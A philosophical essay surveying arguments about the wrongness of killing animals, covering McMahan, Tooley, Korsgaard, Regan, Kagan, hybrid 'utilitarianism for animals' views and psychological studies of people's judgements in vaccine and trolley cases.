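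*Abortion and Infanticide* (Tooley, 1972) ties the right to life to a similar capacity. Tooley argues that a being can have this right only if it has the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences, because otherwise it can't want to continue as one. This would explain why torturing a newborn kitten for an hour seems far worse than killing it, although most adult humans would choose an hour's torture over death. The kitten can want pain to stop without having any concept of itself. Tooley worried that adult cats and dogs may have this concept, in which case people have been killing persons without realising it.

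It is hard to say which animals live only in the present. A cow walking towards greener grass wants to get there, and killing her on the way would thwart that desire. The philosopher Lori Gruen raised a similar objection. In an exchange published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer conceded that animals anticipate the future to different degrees and that our judgements about killing them should reflect this. He mentioned studies in which scrub jays appear to anticipate the future.

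The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why utilitarians couldn't replace self-aware beings too. If the preferences of others can outweigh a person's desire to live, why can't new preferences, which we create and then satisfy? Singer answers that creating a preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. But on this view it would be better if nobody were born, since nobody satisfies all their preferences and every new life would leave some debt outstanding. To avoid this conclusion, Singer adds that some things, such as happiness, may be valuable independently of anyone's preferences.

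McMahan argues that this creates a dilemma. If the happiness in a new life can outweigh the desires that life leaves unsatisfied, then enough new happiness should also outweigh one person's desire to live. Persons would then be replaceable, though replacing one might take many new people. If happiness can't outweigh unsatisfied desires, having children is wrong. *Against Animal Replaceability* proposes to separate utilitarianism from replaceability by restricting what counts as a consequence. Any such restriction would have to exclude the new pig's happiness, even though the farmer kills the old pig partly to make room for the new one.

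McMahan's own solution is to give up on a purely utilitarian defence of persons. He thinks we have a stronger reason to protect a being's interest in its own future than to create an equally good life for another being. An animal's interest may still be weak enough for a better replacement to outweigh it. A person's interest is much stronger, but enough new lives would outweigh even that, so McMahan relies on a constraint against killing to protect persons.

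### Losing a future

On the deprivation view, death harms its victim by taking away the good the rest of its life would have contained. The victim doesn't need to want or imagine this good, so a calf that has never thought about next summer still loses it. The American philosopher Don Marquis agrees with Rachels that killing is wrong mainly because of what the victim loses. Since a dog's life normally has more in it than a frog's, their explanation fits the common view that killing the dog is worse.

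The deprivation view implies that a newborn's death is worse than a 30-year-old's, because the newborn loses more years. McMahan doubts that most people believe this. On a conservative estimate, two out of three human embryos and fetuses die naturally before birth, and societies spend very little on preventing these deaths.

His alternative is the *time-relative interest*. The strength of a being's present interest in a future good depends on how great the good is and on how closely the being's mind is connected to its later self, for example by memories, plans and character. A baby has no plans and will remember nothing of its present life, so its interest in the decades ahead is weak, even though it is the one who will live them.

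The table compares the two views using invented figures. A good year is worth 10 for a human and 5 for a dog. The time-relative interest is the total loss multiplied by the average strength of the victim's connection to its future self, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

| Victim | Years lost | Good per year | Loss on the deprivation view | Connection | Time-relative interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
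| Adult dog | 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Adult human | 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| Newborn baby | 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.02 | 16 |

On the deprivation view, the adult human loses ten times as much as the dog, but her time-relative interest in living is forty times as strong. The baby, who loses the most on the deprivation view, has a time-relative interest only slightly stronger than the dog's. This roughly matches McMahan's view that a baby's interest in living is stronger than that of an animal with a comparable mind, but not much stronger.

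People may disagree most about how good a dog's life is. McMahan grants that a dog about to go for a walk seems to reach peaks of joy that responsible adults seldom reach. But he thinks human lives contain goods that dogs can't have, such as art, deep friendship and the completion of long projects. He also denies that a squirrel's autumn is a tragic waste if it dies before winter and never eats the nuts it buried.

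Even if a dog's year were as good as a human's, the adult human would still lose more by dying, because she has five times as many years left. Length of life can also favour the animal. A young tortoise with 100 years ahead of it, each worth 5, would lose 500 on the deprivation view, more than the adult human. If its connection to its future were 0.1, its time-relative interest would be only 50.

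The argument therefore relies heavily on the discount for weak connections, which is open to doubt. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, you learn that someone will erase all your memories, beliefs and character traits over the next hour and then torture your body. It seems rational to dread the torture. McMahan takes this to show that having the same mind gives you some reason to care about your future, even without the other connections. But many people would dread the torture just as much as they would if they kept their memories. If they are right, a dog's lack of long-term plans is no reason to discount its future pains, and perhaps no reason to discount its pleasures. McMahan could answer that pleasures are different, since the promise of a delightful life after the erasure would be little comfort.

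The time-relative interest also can't fully explain why it is wrong to kill people. With the same figures, a woman with one good year left has an interest of 8, the same as the dog's. Yet almost everyone thinks that killing her would be worse than killing the dog, and McMahan agrees that persons have a protection that doesn't vary with how much they would lose.

### A good of its own

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from an animal's moral standing rather than from how much it loses by dying. Kant thought that only rational beings are ends in themselves and that animals are mere means. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that his principles support a different conclusion.

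Korsgaard argues that animals, like people, are ends in themselves. When someone pursues food, warmth or relief from pain, she treats these things as worth having because they are good for her, and she expects other people to respect that. They are good for her because she can fare well or badly, not because she can reason. She is therefore claiming that the good of any creature that can fare well or badly matters, and that includes animals. Animals can't make or follow moral laws, but those laws can still protect them.

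A more traditional Kantian could reply that the person's claim has force only because a rational being makes it. That reply would also cast doubt on the claims adults make on behalf of babies, who don't yet reason. Korsgaard's distinction between making a law and being protected by it seems a better way to include babies.

Her view gives a clear reason to reject replaceability. She thinks that whatever is good must be good *for* someone, so the new pig's happiness does nothing for the pig that the farmer killed. She similarly doubts that humans are simply more important than animals, because anything important must be important to someone. A dog's life may be all it has, just as a human's is. Her view therefore helps explain why the dog's death matters, but it is less help in deciding who should live when somebody has to die.

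### The lifeboat

Tom Regan, an American defender of animal rights, discussed such a choice in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Four adult humans and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. Unless one goes overboard, all five will drown. Regan thought that mammals with beliefs, desires and some sense of their future have the same inherent value as humans. Yet he said the dog should go, because death would take less from it than from any of the humans.

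This can be consistent with equality. A doctor with one dose of medicine should give it to the patient who would otherwise lose a leg, not to the one who would lose a toe. She doesn't rank one patient above the other by doing so, because equal status requires her to treat equal losses equally, and these losses are unequal.

Regan went further and said it would be right to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans. He refused to add up smaller losses until they outweighed a larger one. Someone who does add them up will disagree, because on the deprivation figures above, eleven dogs together lose 440, more than one human loses.

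We can test Regan's explanation by replacing the dog with a fifth human, a man aged 85. If the size of the loss settles who should go overboard, the old man should go, since he has the least time left. Many people would insist on drawing lots instead. If they would still throw the dog overboard without drawing lots, they can't be relying only on how much each passenger would lose. They must also think that humans, unlike the dog, have a claim to an equal chance, which is a difference in moral status.

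The lifeboat case gives little support to killing animals in ordinary circumstances. If nobody acts, the dog will drown with everyone else, so a dog thrown overboard loses only the short time before the boat would have sunk, while a healthy dog killed in a laboratory loses years of life. Regan opposed harmful experiments on animals even when people would benefit from the results.

### Weighting losses by status

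Shelly Kagan thinks that animals do have a lower moral status than humans, and that their well-being therefore counts for less. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he discusses multiplying a being's well-being by its degree of moral status. If humans have a status of 1 and dogs have a status of, say, 0.1, the dog's loss of 40 counts as 4 against the human's 400.

Unlike McMahan's discount, which applies to future goods and depends on the victim's connection to them, Kagan's weighting also applies to present pain. If a dog and its owner have equally bad toothaches, the dog's counts for a tenth as much. Many people who agree that death takes less from a dog will find this harder to accept.

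Kagan's main argument concerns fairness. Many philosophers think it matters more to help those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains far less good than even an unlucky human's, so if mice had equal status, they would nearly always have a stronger claim to help than humans. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that the claims of mice count for less. One could instead give up the priority for the worse off, or limit it to beings of the same kind. One could also distrust the sense that the result is absurd, since most people grow up eating animals and have an interest in thinking that animals matter little.

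Kagan's view also risks counting the same fact twice. He bases status partly on a being's capacity for well-being, so the dog's simpler life both reduces its loss and lowers the weight of that loss. He can reply that how large a loss is and how much it counts are separate questions, and that equal pains show why we need to ask both. But if status depends on capacities, people with greater capacities should have higher status. Kagan avoids this by recognising only a few broad levels, because finer distinctions would be too hard to live by. The equality of persons then depends on the limits of human psychology, which seems a weak foundation.

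### Humans and animals with similar minds

Some humans are born with such severe cognitive impairments that their mental capacities are, and will remain, no greater than those of some animals. Babies have the potential for greater capacities, and people with dementia once had them, but these humans may have neither that potential nor that past. If capacities determine how wrong it is to kill, killing one of these humans would be no worse, apart from its effects on other people, than killing an animal with a similar mind. Almost everyone thinks it would be much worse. Philosophers call the argument based on these cases the argument from species overlap, or from marginal cases.

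The argument leaves open what we should change. McMahan considers treating such humans as people now treat animals, but finds this repugnant. He also considers giving animals all the protection these humans have, which could make killing a fish as wrong as killing a person. Most people would rather find a morally important difference between these humans and animals.

The simplest suggestion is that belonging to the human species is enough for a higher moral status, but a thought experiment by McMahan counts against it. He imagines scientists replacing genes in chimpanzee embryos with human ones. One animal ends up with over 99% human genes but a chimpanzee's mind, while another has over 99% chimpanzee genes but a human mind. If being human determined moral status, the first would have at least as high a status as the second, which seems wrong.

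John Finnis and Thomas Scanlon instead base a being's status on what is normal for its kind. On this view, humans with severe impairments have the status of rational beings because humans are normally rational. McMahan replies by imagining "Superchimps", chimpanzees that gene therapy has made as intelligent as ten-year-old children. If Superchimps came to outnumber ordinary chimpanzees, rationality would become normal for the species, and the ordinary chimpanzees would gain a higher status without changing.

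Robert Nozick suggested that members of any species may give one another extra weight. Scanlon adds that these humans are born to us, which explains why we might have a duty that visiting Martians would not. But McMahan points out that people will favour almost any group they belong to. In one experiment, participants favoured people they believed shared their tendency to overestimate the number of dots on a screen.

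Even if the tie between humans is morally important, it seems better suited to justifying aid than killing. A father may save his own child instead of a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's child to save his own. Our relationship to other humans might likewise explain why we should rescue a severely impaired man before a dog, but not why we may kill the dog for purposes that would never justify killing the man.

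Kagan suggests that a being has a somewhat higher moral status if it could have been a person. A severely impaired human could have been one if she had developed differently, which may give her a higher status than a dog. But this difference would shrink if scientists could give dogs human minds.

McMahan concludes that animals matter more than people suppose and that humans with the most severe impairments have a lower status than people suppose. A more cautious response is to keep full protection for every human, because people have often misjudged one another's capacities with terrible results. We may misjudge animals' capacities too, which is a reason to protect them better.

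### The injected kitten

Tooley's kitten tests whether the potential to become a person gives a being a right to life. He imagines a chemical that, injected into a kitten's brain, makes it grow into a cat that can think and use language like an adult human. His argument runs as follows:

1. A cat that had developed such a mind would have the same right to life as an adult human.
2. It would not be seriously wrong to leave a newborn kitten uninjected and kill it instead.
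3. Stopping the transformation before the kitten becomes a person is morally no different from not starting it.
4. So it would not be seriously wrong to stop the transformation, even by killing the injected kitten.
5. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus or newborn, so this potential gives neither of them a right to life.

The third step relies on Tooley's symmetry principle. Unlike the poisoning in the whisky case, the transformation leads to something good, so he is comparing preventing a benefit with failing to provide it. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing can say that not injecting the kitten merely withholds a benefit, while stopping the transformation takes one away. Tooley's argument gives this opponent no independent reason to accept the third step, so the objection succeeds against the argument as it stands.

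A less successful objection is that the symmetry principle does not apply, because it allows no other morally significant consequences and killing the kitten also ends its ordinary life as a cat. Tooley mentions a second chemical that neutralises the first, so somebody could turn the injected kitten back into an ordinary one and then kill it. If neither act is seriously wrong, it is hard to see why killing the injected kitten directly would be.

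Another objection is that a human's potential is natural, while the kitten's comes from an injection. McMahan gives a good reason to doubt that this difference matters. Suppose that brain damage leaves a fetus unable to become a person without treatment, but doctors can and will restore the missing tissue. It is implausible that the fetus's moral status drops sharply after the injury and rises again after the treatment.

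Even without the third step, we can ask how bad it would be to kill the injected kitten, which depends on what death takes from it. Suppose it and an ordinary kitten each have 15 years ahead of them. The injected kitten's years are worth 10 each once it has a human-like mind, and the ordinary kitten's are worth 5. On the deprivation view, the injected kitten loses 150 and the ordinary one 75, so killing the injected kitten is seriously wrong if we take the loss of a person's life seriously, even if potential gives it no right to life. McMahan's account multiplies each loss by the kitten's connection to its future self. If that connection is 0.02 for both, as it is for a baby, their time-relative interests are only 3 and 1.5, and killing the injected kitten is only slightly worse than killing any other kitten.

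McMahan also challenges the claim that potential gives a being moral status with a case that doesn't compare stopping a process with not starting it. Suppose we discovered that dogs had always been able to become persons, but only through exhausting training from puppyhood that nobody had ever tried. We would owe respect to any dog that completed the training, but we would hardly conclude that every other dog had always had a person's status. A defender of potential could limit the claim to beings that will develop without such intervention, since an untrained dog will never become a person, whereas the injected kitten will if nobody interferes.

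That would give the injected kitten the same protection as a newborn baby. Tooley denied that protection to both. He accepted that killing a baby soon after birth is permissible and suggested a week as a practical limit. Someone who finds this intolerable but would still allow the injected kitten's death needs a reason other than potential to protect babies, most likely their species membership.

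## Whether animals may be killed to save more animals

Low moral status affects one kitten and five similar kittens equally, so whether we may kill the one to save the five depends on whether a constraint forbids it. Thomson would allow us to kill one chicken to save five, and Kagan expects most people to agree in the case of rabbits. Few people would allow killing one human to save five, except in special cases such as the trolley case.

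*Three and a half ways to a hybrid view in animal ethics* (Killoren and Streiffer, 2022) offers a more exact comparison, using two cases. In the first, a virus will kill five pigs unless a vet develops a vaccine, and she can do so only by infecting a healthy sixth pig, which will die. In the second, all six are human. Most people would refuse to infect the human, but many seem ready to infect the pig.

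Thomson went further than the chicken case requires by denying that a chicken has any claim not to be killed, even for somebody's dinner. But Killoren and Streiffer read her as accepting constraints against causing animals pain.

### Utilitarianism for animals

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known explanation of the difference in 1974, with the formula "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this formula, we should maximise the happiness of all living beings, subject to strict constraints on what we may do to humans. We may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others, but we may sacrifice an animal if the benefit is greater than the animal's loss. Nozick himself dismissed the formula almost as soon as he introduced it, as Fischer, Palmer and Kasperbauer (2021) point out in *Hybrid theories, psychological plausibility, and the human/animal divide*.

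A theory with this structure is a *hybrid view*. It implies that the vet should infect the pig. It also implies that, as far as the greater good is concerned, the doctrine of doing and allowing does not apply to animals, so killing one pig is no harder to justify than letting one die.

McMahan defends a hybrid view in *The Ethics of Killing*, dividing morality into a *morality of interests*, which covers animals and people, and a *morality of respect*, which protects only persons. His main evidence concerns age. Most people think murdering an old man is just as wrong as murdering a young one, although the young man loses far more. But killing an old dog seems less objectionable than killing a young dog with the same mental capacities. McMahan infers that killing an animal is wrong because of what the animal loses, whereas killing a person is wrong mainly because it fails to respect the person's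 worth, which doesn't decrease with age.

The case of the two dogs is good evidence that how much an animal would lose by dying affects how wrong it is to kill it. The case is weaker evidence that no constraint against killing protects dogs, because such a constraint could be stronger for animals with more to lose.

McMahan also needs to explain why worth stops rising once a being counts as a person, because if it depends on mental capacities, cleverer people should have more of it. He considers treating worth as what John Rawls called a range property, such as being inside a circle, which is equally true of every point within it, however close to the edge. Competence to make decisions seems to work this way, since someone who fully understands a choice gains no stronger right to make it by being cleverer. But competence serves the purpose of reaching a sensible decision, and extra intelligence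 is more than that purpose requires. Worth serves no purpose, so McMahan concedes that the comparison fails and leaves the problem open.

The hybrid view also allows trivial benefits to add up. Suppose a dog would lose 40 units of good by dying, as in the earlier example, and its death would entertain 4,001 people, giving each of them 0.01 units. The total benefit is 40.01, so Nozick's formula permits the killing. Its defenders could refuse to count such small pleasures, but then they would no longer be utilitarians about animals.

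### The search for a basis

Killoren and Streiffer ask what difference between humans and animals could justify a hybrid view. Autonomy is an obvious candidate, and Kagan thinks humans have more of it, partly because their preferences reach further into the future and concern more aspects of their lives. Killoren and Streiffer reply that on this measure a woman would become much less autonomous between the ages of 20 and 80, just because she had less future to plan. They add that a monk who wanted only to perform a few religious duties would be far less autonomous than an aesthete with detailed tastes.

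They suggest that a defender of the hybrid view could grant that pigs are as autonomous as people and argue instead that only human autonomy is valuable in itself:

1. Something is good in itself for an individual only if that individual is able to value it.
2. Animals can't value their own autonomy, because they have no concept of it.
3. So, unless it is valuable in some other way, an animal's autonomy has no moral value in itself.
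4. Human autonomy does have such value, and it is a kind of value that we may not destroy merely to preserve more of it.

The last step adapts an idea of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it a mistake to destroy a fine statue just to make a slightly better one. Many people would trade the statue but agree that we may not treat humans this way. On this argument, infecting the human destroys something we may not trade, but an infected pig loses only things we may, such as its enjoyment of food and company.

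The first step is doubtful, because health seems good for a plant even though plants can't value anything. The last step is no easier to defend, because friendship also seems to be something we shouldn't trade for slightly more friendship elsewhere, and Killoren and Streiffer think pigs can probably have friends.

Their other main proposal begins with the five who need rescuing. By default, everyone is entitled to be treated as well as they would be if we did whatever was best overall. We may treat someone worse only if she has a deep commitment that calls for it. Mother Teresa, for example, might be committed to giving her share of a cake to somebody who would enjoy it less. The five pigs have no such commitments, so they are entitled to the vaccine. People, the argument goes, are different because they regard themselves as ends in themselves. They therefore oppose being killed for others'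 benefit, and consistency requires them to oppose such killing even when it would save them.

This would be little comfort to five people begging for the vaccine, whom the doctor would have to tell that their own principles required their deaths. It also implies that we would have to push a human in front of a trolley if that saved enough pigs, since pigs never give up their entitlement. Few defenders of the hybrid view would accept this. I think the argument goes wrong because it tries to base the constraint on the attitudes of the people who would benefit from breaking it, while the person the doctor would infect plays almost no part in it.

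Killoren and Streiffer end by considering relationships. Killing a stranger creates a relationship between killer and victim, and perhaps that relationship matters morally. However, the vet's pig becomes her victim too, so we would still need to know why the relationship matters less when the victim is a pig.

Fischer and colleagues argue that if a moral theory should be one that ordinary people can understand and follow, hybrid theories deserve consideration, because the division between humans and animals is deeply rooted in human psychology. They suspect that a realistic theory would need at least three categories rather than two, and they insist that taking a bias into account is different from endorsing it. But their argument concerns which principles people could live by, so it gives the pig's killer an excuse for drawing the line where she does while doing little to justify it.

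### Equal constraints

Regan's rights view implies the opposite about the pig. He thought that many animals share with humans an inherent value that gives them a right to respectful treatment, and that we violate this right when we harm them merely to produce a better overall outcome. Kahane and Caviola describe a view of this kind, on which we may not sacrifice humans or animals for the greater good of either.

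The best argument that a constraint against killing protects animals applies the argument from species overlap to the vaccine case, in which infecting one would save five. Suppose that all six are human orphans whose minds are, and will remain, no more developed than a pig's. Most of us would still refuse to infect one to save the other five. If we think that a constraint protects that orphan, we have to explain why it doesn't protect a pig.

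According to Killoren and Streiffer, Regan counted normal mammals over a year old as having the right, but allowed that utilitarianism might be appropriate for sentient animals with simpler minds. On this view an adult rabbit has the right, but it is less certain whether Thomson's chicken does. Regan therefore accepts that there is a line, and his disagreement with Nozick's formula is partly about where it falls.

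Kagan objects that equal constraints are too strict when human lives are at stake. A starving castaway may not kill another person for food, so on this view she may not kill a deer either. One could reply that saving a human life is important enough to override the deer's right, but if the constraints are equally strong, a threshold low enough to allow this would seem to let her kill a person for the same benefit. Regan's verdict on the lifeboat doesn't help, because that dog would have drowned anyway.

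### Constraints that weaken with status

In *2016 Annual Uehiro Lecture 2*, Kagan (2016) extended his hierarchy of moral status from well-being to rights. He proposed that animals have different rights from people and from one another. He isn't a deontologist, so he offered this as advice to people who believe in constraints.

His main argument against the hybrid view is that capacities such as autonomy come in degrees. Many animals can choose what to do and act on their preferences to some extent. If that ability gives humans strong protection against being killed for the greater good, it is odd that a lesser ability should give animals none. Killoren and Streiffer's objection to how Kagan measures autonomy does not undermine this argument, which requires only that animals have some autonomy.

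On this view, constraints protect animals but have lower thresholds than for humans. To illustrate with invented figures, let *s* be a being's moral status, from 0 to 1, and suppose we may kill one being only if this saves at least 1 + 1,000*s* others of the same kind. The table gives humans the same constraint on both views.

| Victim | Status (*s*) | Lives saved to justify killing one: graded constraints | Lives saved to justify killing one: hybrid view |
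|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 101 | 2 |
| Rabbit | 0.02 | 21 | 2 |
| Chicken | 0.004 | 5 | 2 |

Both views allow us to kill one chicken to save five, so Thomson's verdict doesn't support one over the other. They disagree about killing one chicken to save two, about Kagan's rabbits, and about the dog on the narrow road. Under the hybrid view, the driver may run over the dog to reach two others, but under graded constraints she may not. Anyone who accepts the chicken case but hesitates over the dogs has some reason to prefer graded constraints.

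The example does not yet work across species. On the earlier figures for time-relative interests, saving one person does as much good as saving 40 dogs. That is fewer than the 101 required, so we could not kill a dog to save a human life, which hardly anyone would accept. Kagan can avoid this result by also giving the dog's interest a tenth of the weight, so that saving the person does as much good as saving 400 dogs. But the dog's low status then both weakens the constraint that protects it and makes its loss matter less, and a critic could reasonably ask why it should do both.

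Kahane and Caviola describe a simpler alternative, on which we may sacrifice lower animals for higher ones but constraints are equally strong within each level. This allows us to kill a dog to save a person without any calculation. A serious drawback is that it also makes killing one slug to save five slugs as hard to justify as killing one human to save five humans.

### One theory with different working rules

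In *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans?*, Sebo (2022) argues that we don't have to choose between a single moral theory and a hybrid one. He separates what makes an act right from the rules that help people act rightly. On his view, one theory can apply to every sentient being, while the best rules to follow in practice are fairly Kantian for humans, fairly utilitarian for insects and somewhere in between for most other animals.

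He thinks both utilitarians and believers in rights could end up with such rules. Utilitarians should distrust calculations that favour killing one to save five, because people are biased and often wrong about consequences. They will do more good by respecting constraints most of the time. Believers in rights who accept thresholds should recognise that many public decisions affect millions of animals, and so often reach those thresholds.

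Several differences then lead to different rules for humans and insects. A human probably has more at stake than an ant. People can agree on laws and follow them. There are about eight billion humans and quintillions of other animals, so nobody can attend to each ant. Animals also have conflicting needs, since any climate or building that suits some will harm others. Circumstances matter as well as species, so Sebo would have us think in more Kantian terms about a mouse that lives with us than about mice in general when we make public policy.

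His proposal doesn't excuse the current killing of billions of animals a year for food and research, which he thinks is wrong. He adds that even if it were permissible to save one human instead of a million mice, it might not be permissible to kill a million mice to save one human.

Sebo objects that hybrid views leave conflicts between humans and animals unresolved. If we must kill either a person or 10,000 dogs, he says, "Kantianism for people, utilitarianism for animals" doesn't settle which. This seems unfair to Nozick's version, which gives priority to the constraint on harming humans and so implies that we should spare the person. The objection works better against theories that combine two sets of principles without specifying which takes priority.

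On Killoren and Streiffer's definition, Sebo's view would not be a genuine hybrid, because its different rules don't reflect a basic difference in moral status. This makes the view easier to defend but less helpful to the vet. She knows that infecting one pig will save five, so rules designed for uncertainty and bias are of little use to her. Infecting the pig is right on a utilitarian theory, but wrong on a rights theory unless five lives are enough to reach the threshold. Sebo deliberately leaves open which of these theories is true.

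### Whether the reasons against killing apply to animals

A constraint on killing animals needs a justification, whichever position we start from. The three rationales for the doctrine of doing and allowing appeal to a person's say over his own body, to what he has without the agent's help, and to his protection from imposition. All three were developed for human victims, and some apply to a pig better than others.

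Quinn's appeal to a say over one's own body fits animals worst. In a passage that McMahan quotes, Quinn says that such rights bind other people only through the will of the person who has them. The most important reason not to kill someone may be that she chooses not to be killed, or would choose this if she considered the matter. A pig can struggle when the vet takes hold of it, but McMahan argues that reacting to a threat is different from opposing one's own death, which requires an idea of one's life continuing or ending. He thinks that very few animals, if any, have that idea.

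Asking what the pig *would* choose doesn't help much. We can say what a sleeping woman would choose because she has values and plans when she is awake. To say what a pig would choose about its death, we would have to imagine it with a mind it has never had. The pig does object to the needle and to being held down, so Quinn's reasoning could give it some say over how people handle it. But that reasoning gives the pig little protection against a painless death in its sleep. This is close to Thomson's position that constraints protect animals from pain but not from being killed.

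Kamm's rationale transfers to animals more easily, because it depends on the victim's situation and not on its mind. The healthy pig would stay alive without the vet's help, while the five sick pigs can survive only with it. The same is true of the six humans. The fact that a farm pig lives only because somebody feeds it doesn't change this. A baby depends on its parents in the same way, and a father who smothers his baby can't say that he took back only what he had been providing.

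It is still unclear whether this fact gives the pig a claim. Thomson would say that a pig has no claim to its life. Kamm's rationale therefore shows where the line between killing and letting die would fall for pigs if they had claims, but it can't establish that they do.

On Woollard's rationale, an agent may allow harm to an animal just as she may to a person, because her arm belongs to her whether a man or a zebra is drowning. But the constraint against doing harm applies to an animal only if the animal's body belongs to it.

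A pig legally belongs to the farmer, but this doesn't settle the moral question, since the law once allowed people to own other people. Woollard thought control over our bodies was important partly because it lets us pursue our own goals. Pigs have goals too, such as finding food and company, although theirs are more immediate than ours. If having goals is enough to give the pig a claim to its own body, the vet wrongs it by using that body to save the others, but she doesn't if such a claim requires a plan for one's life.

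A pig also has no duties, so nobody can require it to give up anything for the sake of other pigs. Others can override its control of its body only by interfering with it. If its body belongs to it in any sense, only a constraint on interference can protect that control.

One rationale therefore mostly fails for animals, another applies to them if they have claims, and the third applies if having simple goals is enough. This modestly supports graded constraints, because it is easier to believe that a pig has some claim to its body, though a weaker one than a human has, than that it has none. But someone who thinks only Quinn identified the real reason against killing people can consistently accept the hybrid view.

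### Respect for persons and the newborn baby

McMahan suggests that the distinction between killing and letting die matters because we owe persons respect. If so, killing a person shows a kind of disrespect that letting her die need not, while killing an animal is no worse in itself than letting it die.

McMahan draws part of his evidence from abortion. He counts removing a fetus whole from the womb as letting it die, but few opponents of abortion would think it an improvement if surgeons did this instead of killing the fetus in the womb. He infers that the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter here, perhaps because a fetus isn't a person.

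He contrasts this with a three-year-old who will die unless his biological mother, who gave him up for adoption at birth, lets doctors connect him to her body. Many of McMahan's students thought she could refuse. In a second version, the adoptive parents have connected her by force, and she can avoid damage to her kidneys only by killing the child before she disconnects herself. Most of the students who thought she could refuse in the first version thought it would be wrong for her to kill him in the second. The distinction between killing and letting die does seem to matter when the victim is a three-year-old.

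McMahan warns that our intuitions about animals are biased, which complicates the obvious test of comparing killing an animal with letting one die. If we see no difference, that may be because we hardly object to killing animals at all. As a possible counterexample, he mentions that many pet owners who think their pet would be better off dead would much rather it died naturally than have a vet kill it. He suggests they have come to see the pet as something like a person, or are responding to a taboo on killing. Their reluctance is in any case poor evidence about a doctrine concerned with harm, since they believe death would benefit the animal.

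He also speculates that respect may be partly a matter of convention. If everyone believes that killing someone is a graver insult than letting her die, then killing her may be a graver insult for that reason. A pig can't share the convention, so this explanation would also leave it unprotected. But McMahan doubts that convention fully explains the difference between killing and letting die, even for people.

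The main difficulty for McMahan's suggestion is newborn babies, who are not persons either. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* objects that common sense applies the distinction between killing and letting die to them, even if they are premature. Persson and Savulescu report this common-sense view without defending it, but it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on common sense to show that killing a person is worse than letting her die.

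Suppose that all six patients in the vaccine case are newborn orphans. Hardly anyone would let the doctor infect a healthy baby to save the other five, and since the babies are orphans, parents' claims can't explain why. Quinn's rationale can't explain it either, because a baby can't oppose its own death any more than a pig can. Nor does a baby value its autonomy or regard itself as an end in itself, so Killoren and Streiffer's two main proposals also leave it unprotected. Kamm's rationale does protect the baby, who would go on living without the doctor's help, but it also protects the pig.

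McMahan could accept that the baby has no such protection, since he already thinks that a newborn has a lower moral status than an older child. Writing about Rachels, McMahan draws out the principle that if we may treat an animal in some way because it lacks certain properties, then other things being equal, we may treat a human who lacks them in the same way. In the vaccine case, this means that if a doctor may infect the pig because it isn't a person, the doctor may infect the orphan too.

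Most people will find that harder to believe than any theory about respect. They can appeal to the baby's species or potential, but neither makes the baby a person, so they would be giving up McMahan's explanation. If a constraint protects the orphan, who has never had a will that could oppose being killed, then the pig's lack of such a will can't be enough to show that the vet may infect the pig.

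## What people judge when the victims are animals

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about the vet often assume that most people would let her infect the pig, and much of the hybrid view's appeal comes from the belief that it matches common sense. Psychologists have tested this belief by asking people to judge versions of the vaccine and trolley cases with animals in place of humans.

### The human baseline

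In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues put three trolley cases to 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% would turn the trolley from five workers towards one, 72% would do so in the loop case, and 51% would push a large man off a footbridge. The percentages varied a good deal between countries, but the three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

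The footbridge result is surprising because Thomson and most other philosophers treat pushing the man as obviously wrong. All the participants had chosen to visit the site, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the figure may be too high for the general population. But the result still suggests that not everybody accepts a strong constraint against killing humans, so a fair comparison with animals asks similar people the same question about both.

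### Pigs, zebras and people

*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, reports such comparisons from ten studies with 4,662 participants. The first was the vaccine study described earlier, in which 905 Americans rated killing ten to save a hundred of the same species from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). They judged killing humans much worse than killing any of the animals. While 65% ruled out killing ten humans no matter how many it saved, only 25% ruled out killing ten pigs.

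The participants who named a number gave a median of 100 for humans, 45 for chimpanzees and 50 for each of the other animals. If people were utilitarians about pigs, they should have been willing to kill ten to save eleven. However, the participants had just read a story in which killing ten would save a hundred, which may have influenced their answers.

In the second study, 400 people judged a trolley case involving either humans or zebras. The table gives the average ratings from these two studies and from two others in which the animals had greater capacities than the humans.

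| What the agent does | Human victims | Animal victims |
|---|---|---|
| Infects 10 to save 100 | 2.85 | 4.33 (pandas) to 4.85 (pigs) |
| Turns a trolley from five towards one | 4.19 | 5.03 (zebras) |
| Pushes one off a footbridge to save five | 2.86 | 3.95 (zebras) |
| Kills 10 to save 100, where the humans have severe cognitive impairments | 3.47 | 4.43 (chimpanzees) |
| Kills 10 to save 100, where the humans are in a persistent vegetative state | 3.10 | 3.80 (puppies) |

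Participants thought it worse to push a zebra off a bridge than to turn a trolley towards one, and the difference was about as large as for humans. This is hard to reconcile with the hybrid view. If only the number of surviving zebras mattered, how the one zebra died should make no difference.

### Animals with greater capacities than the humans

People may protect humans more strongly than animals because they think humans have more complex minds or suffer more. To test the first explanation, Caviola and colleagues described chimpanzees that could communicate, form relationships and to some extent plan ahead, and human patients who were less intelligent than the chimpanzees. The 233 participants rated the chimpanzees as more cognitively capable but still judged it worse to kill the patients.

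To test the second explanation, the researchers compared patients in a persistent vegetative state, who would never feel anything again, with puppies that felt pain intensely. Participants said harming the puppies would be more unpleasant, but killing the patients would be more wrong. Tony Bland was in the same condition as these patients, and Lord Keith thought death would not harm him at all. Some participants may have doubted the description, since they rated how much the patients could suffer at 3.32 on average, on a scale where 1 meant not at all. But they rated the puppies at 7.90, so these doubts can hardly explain why they thought killing the patients was more wrong. Others may have been thinking of the patients' families.

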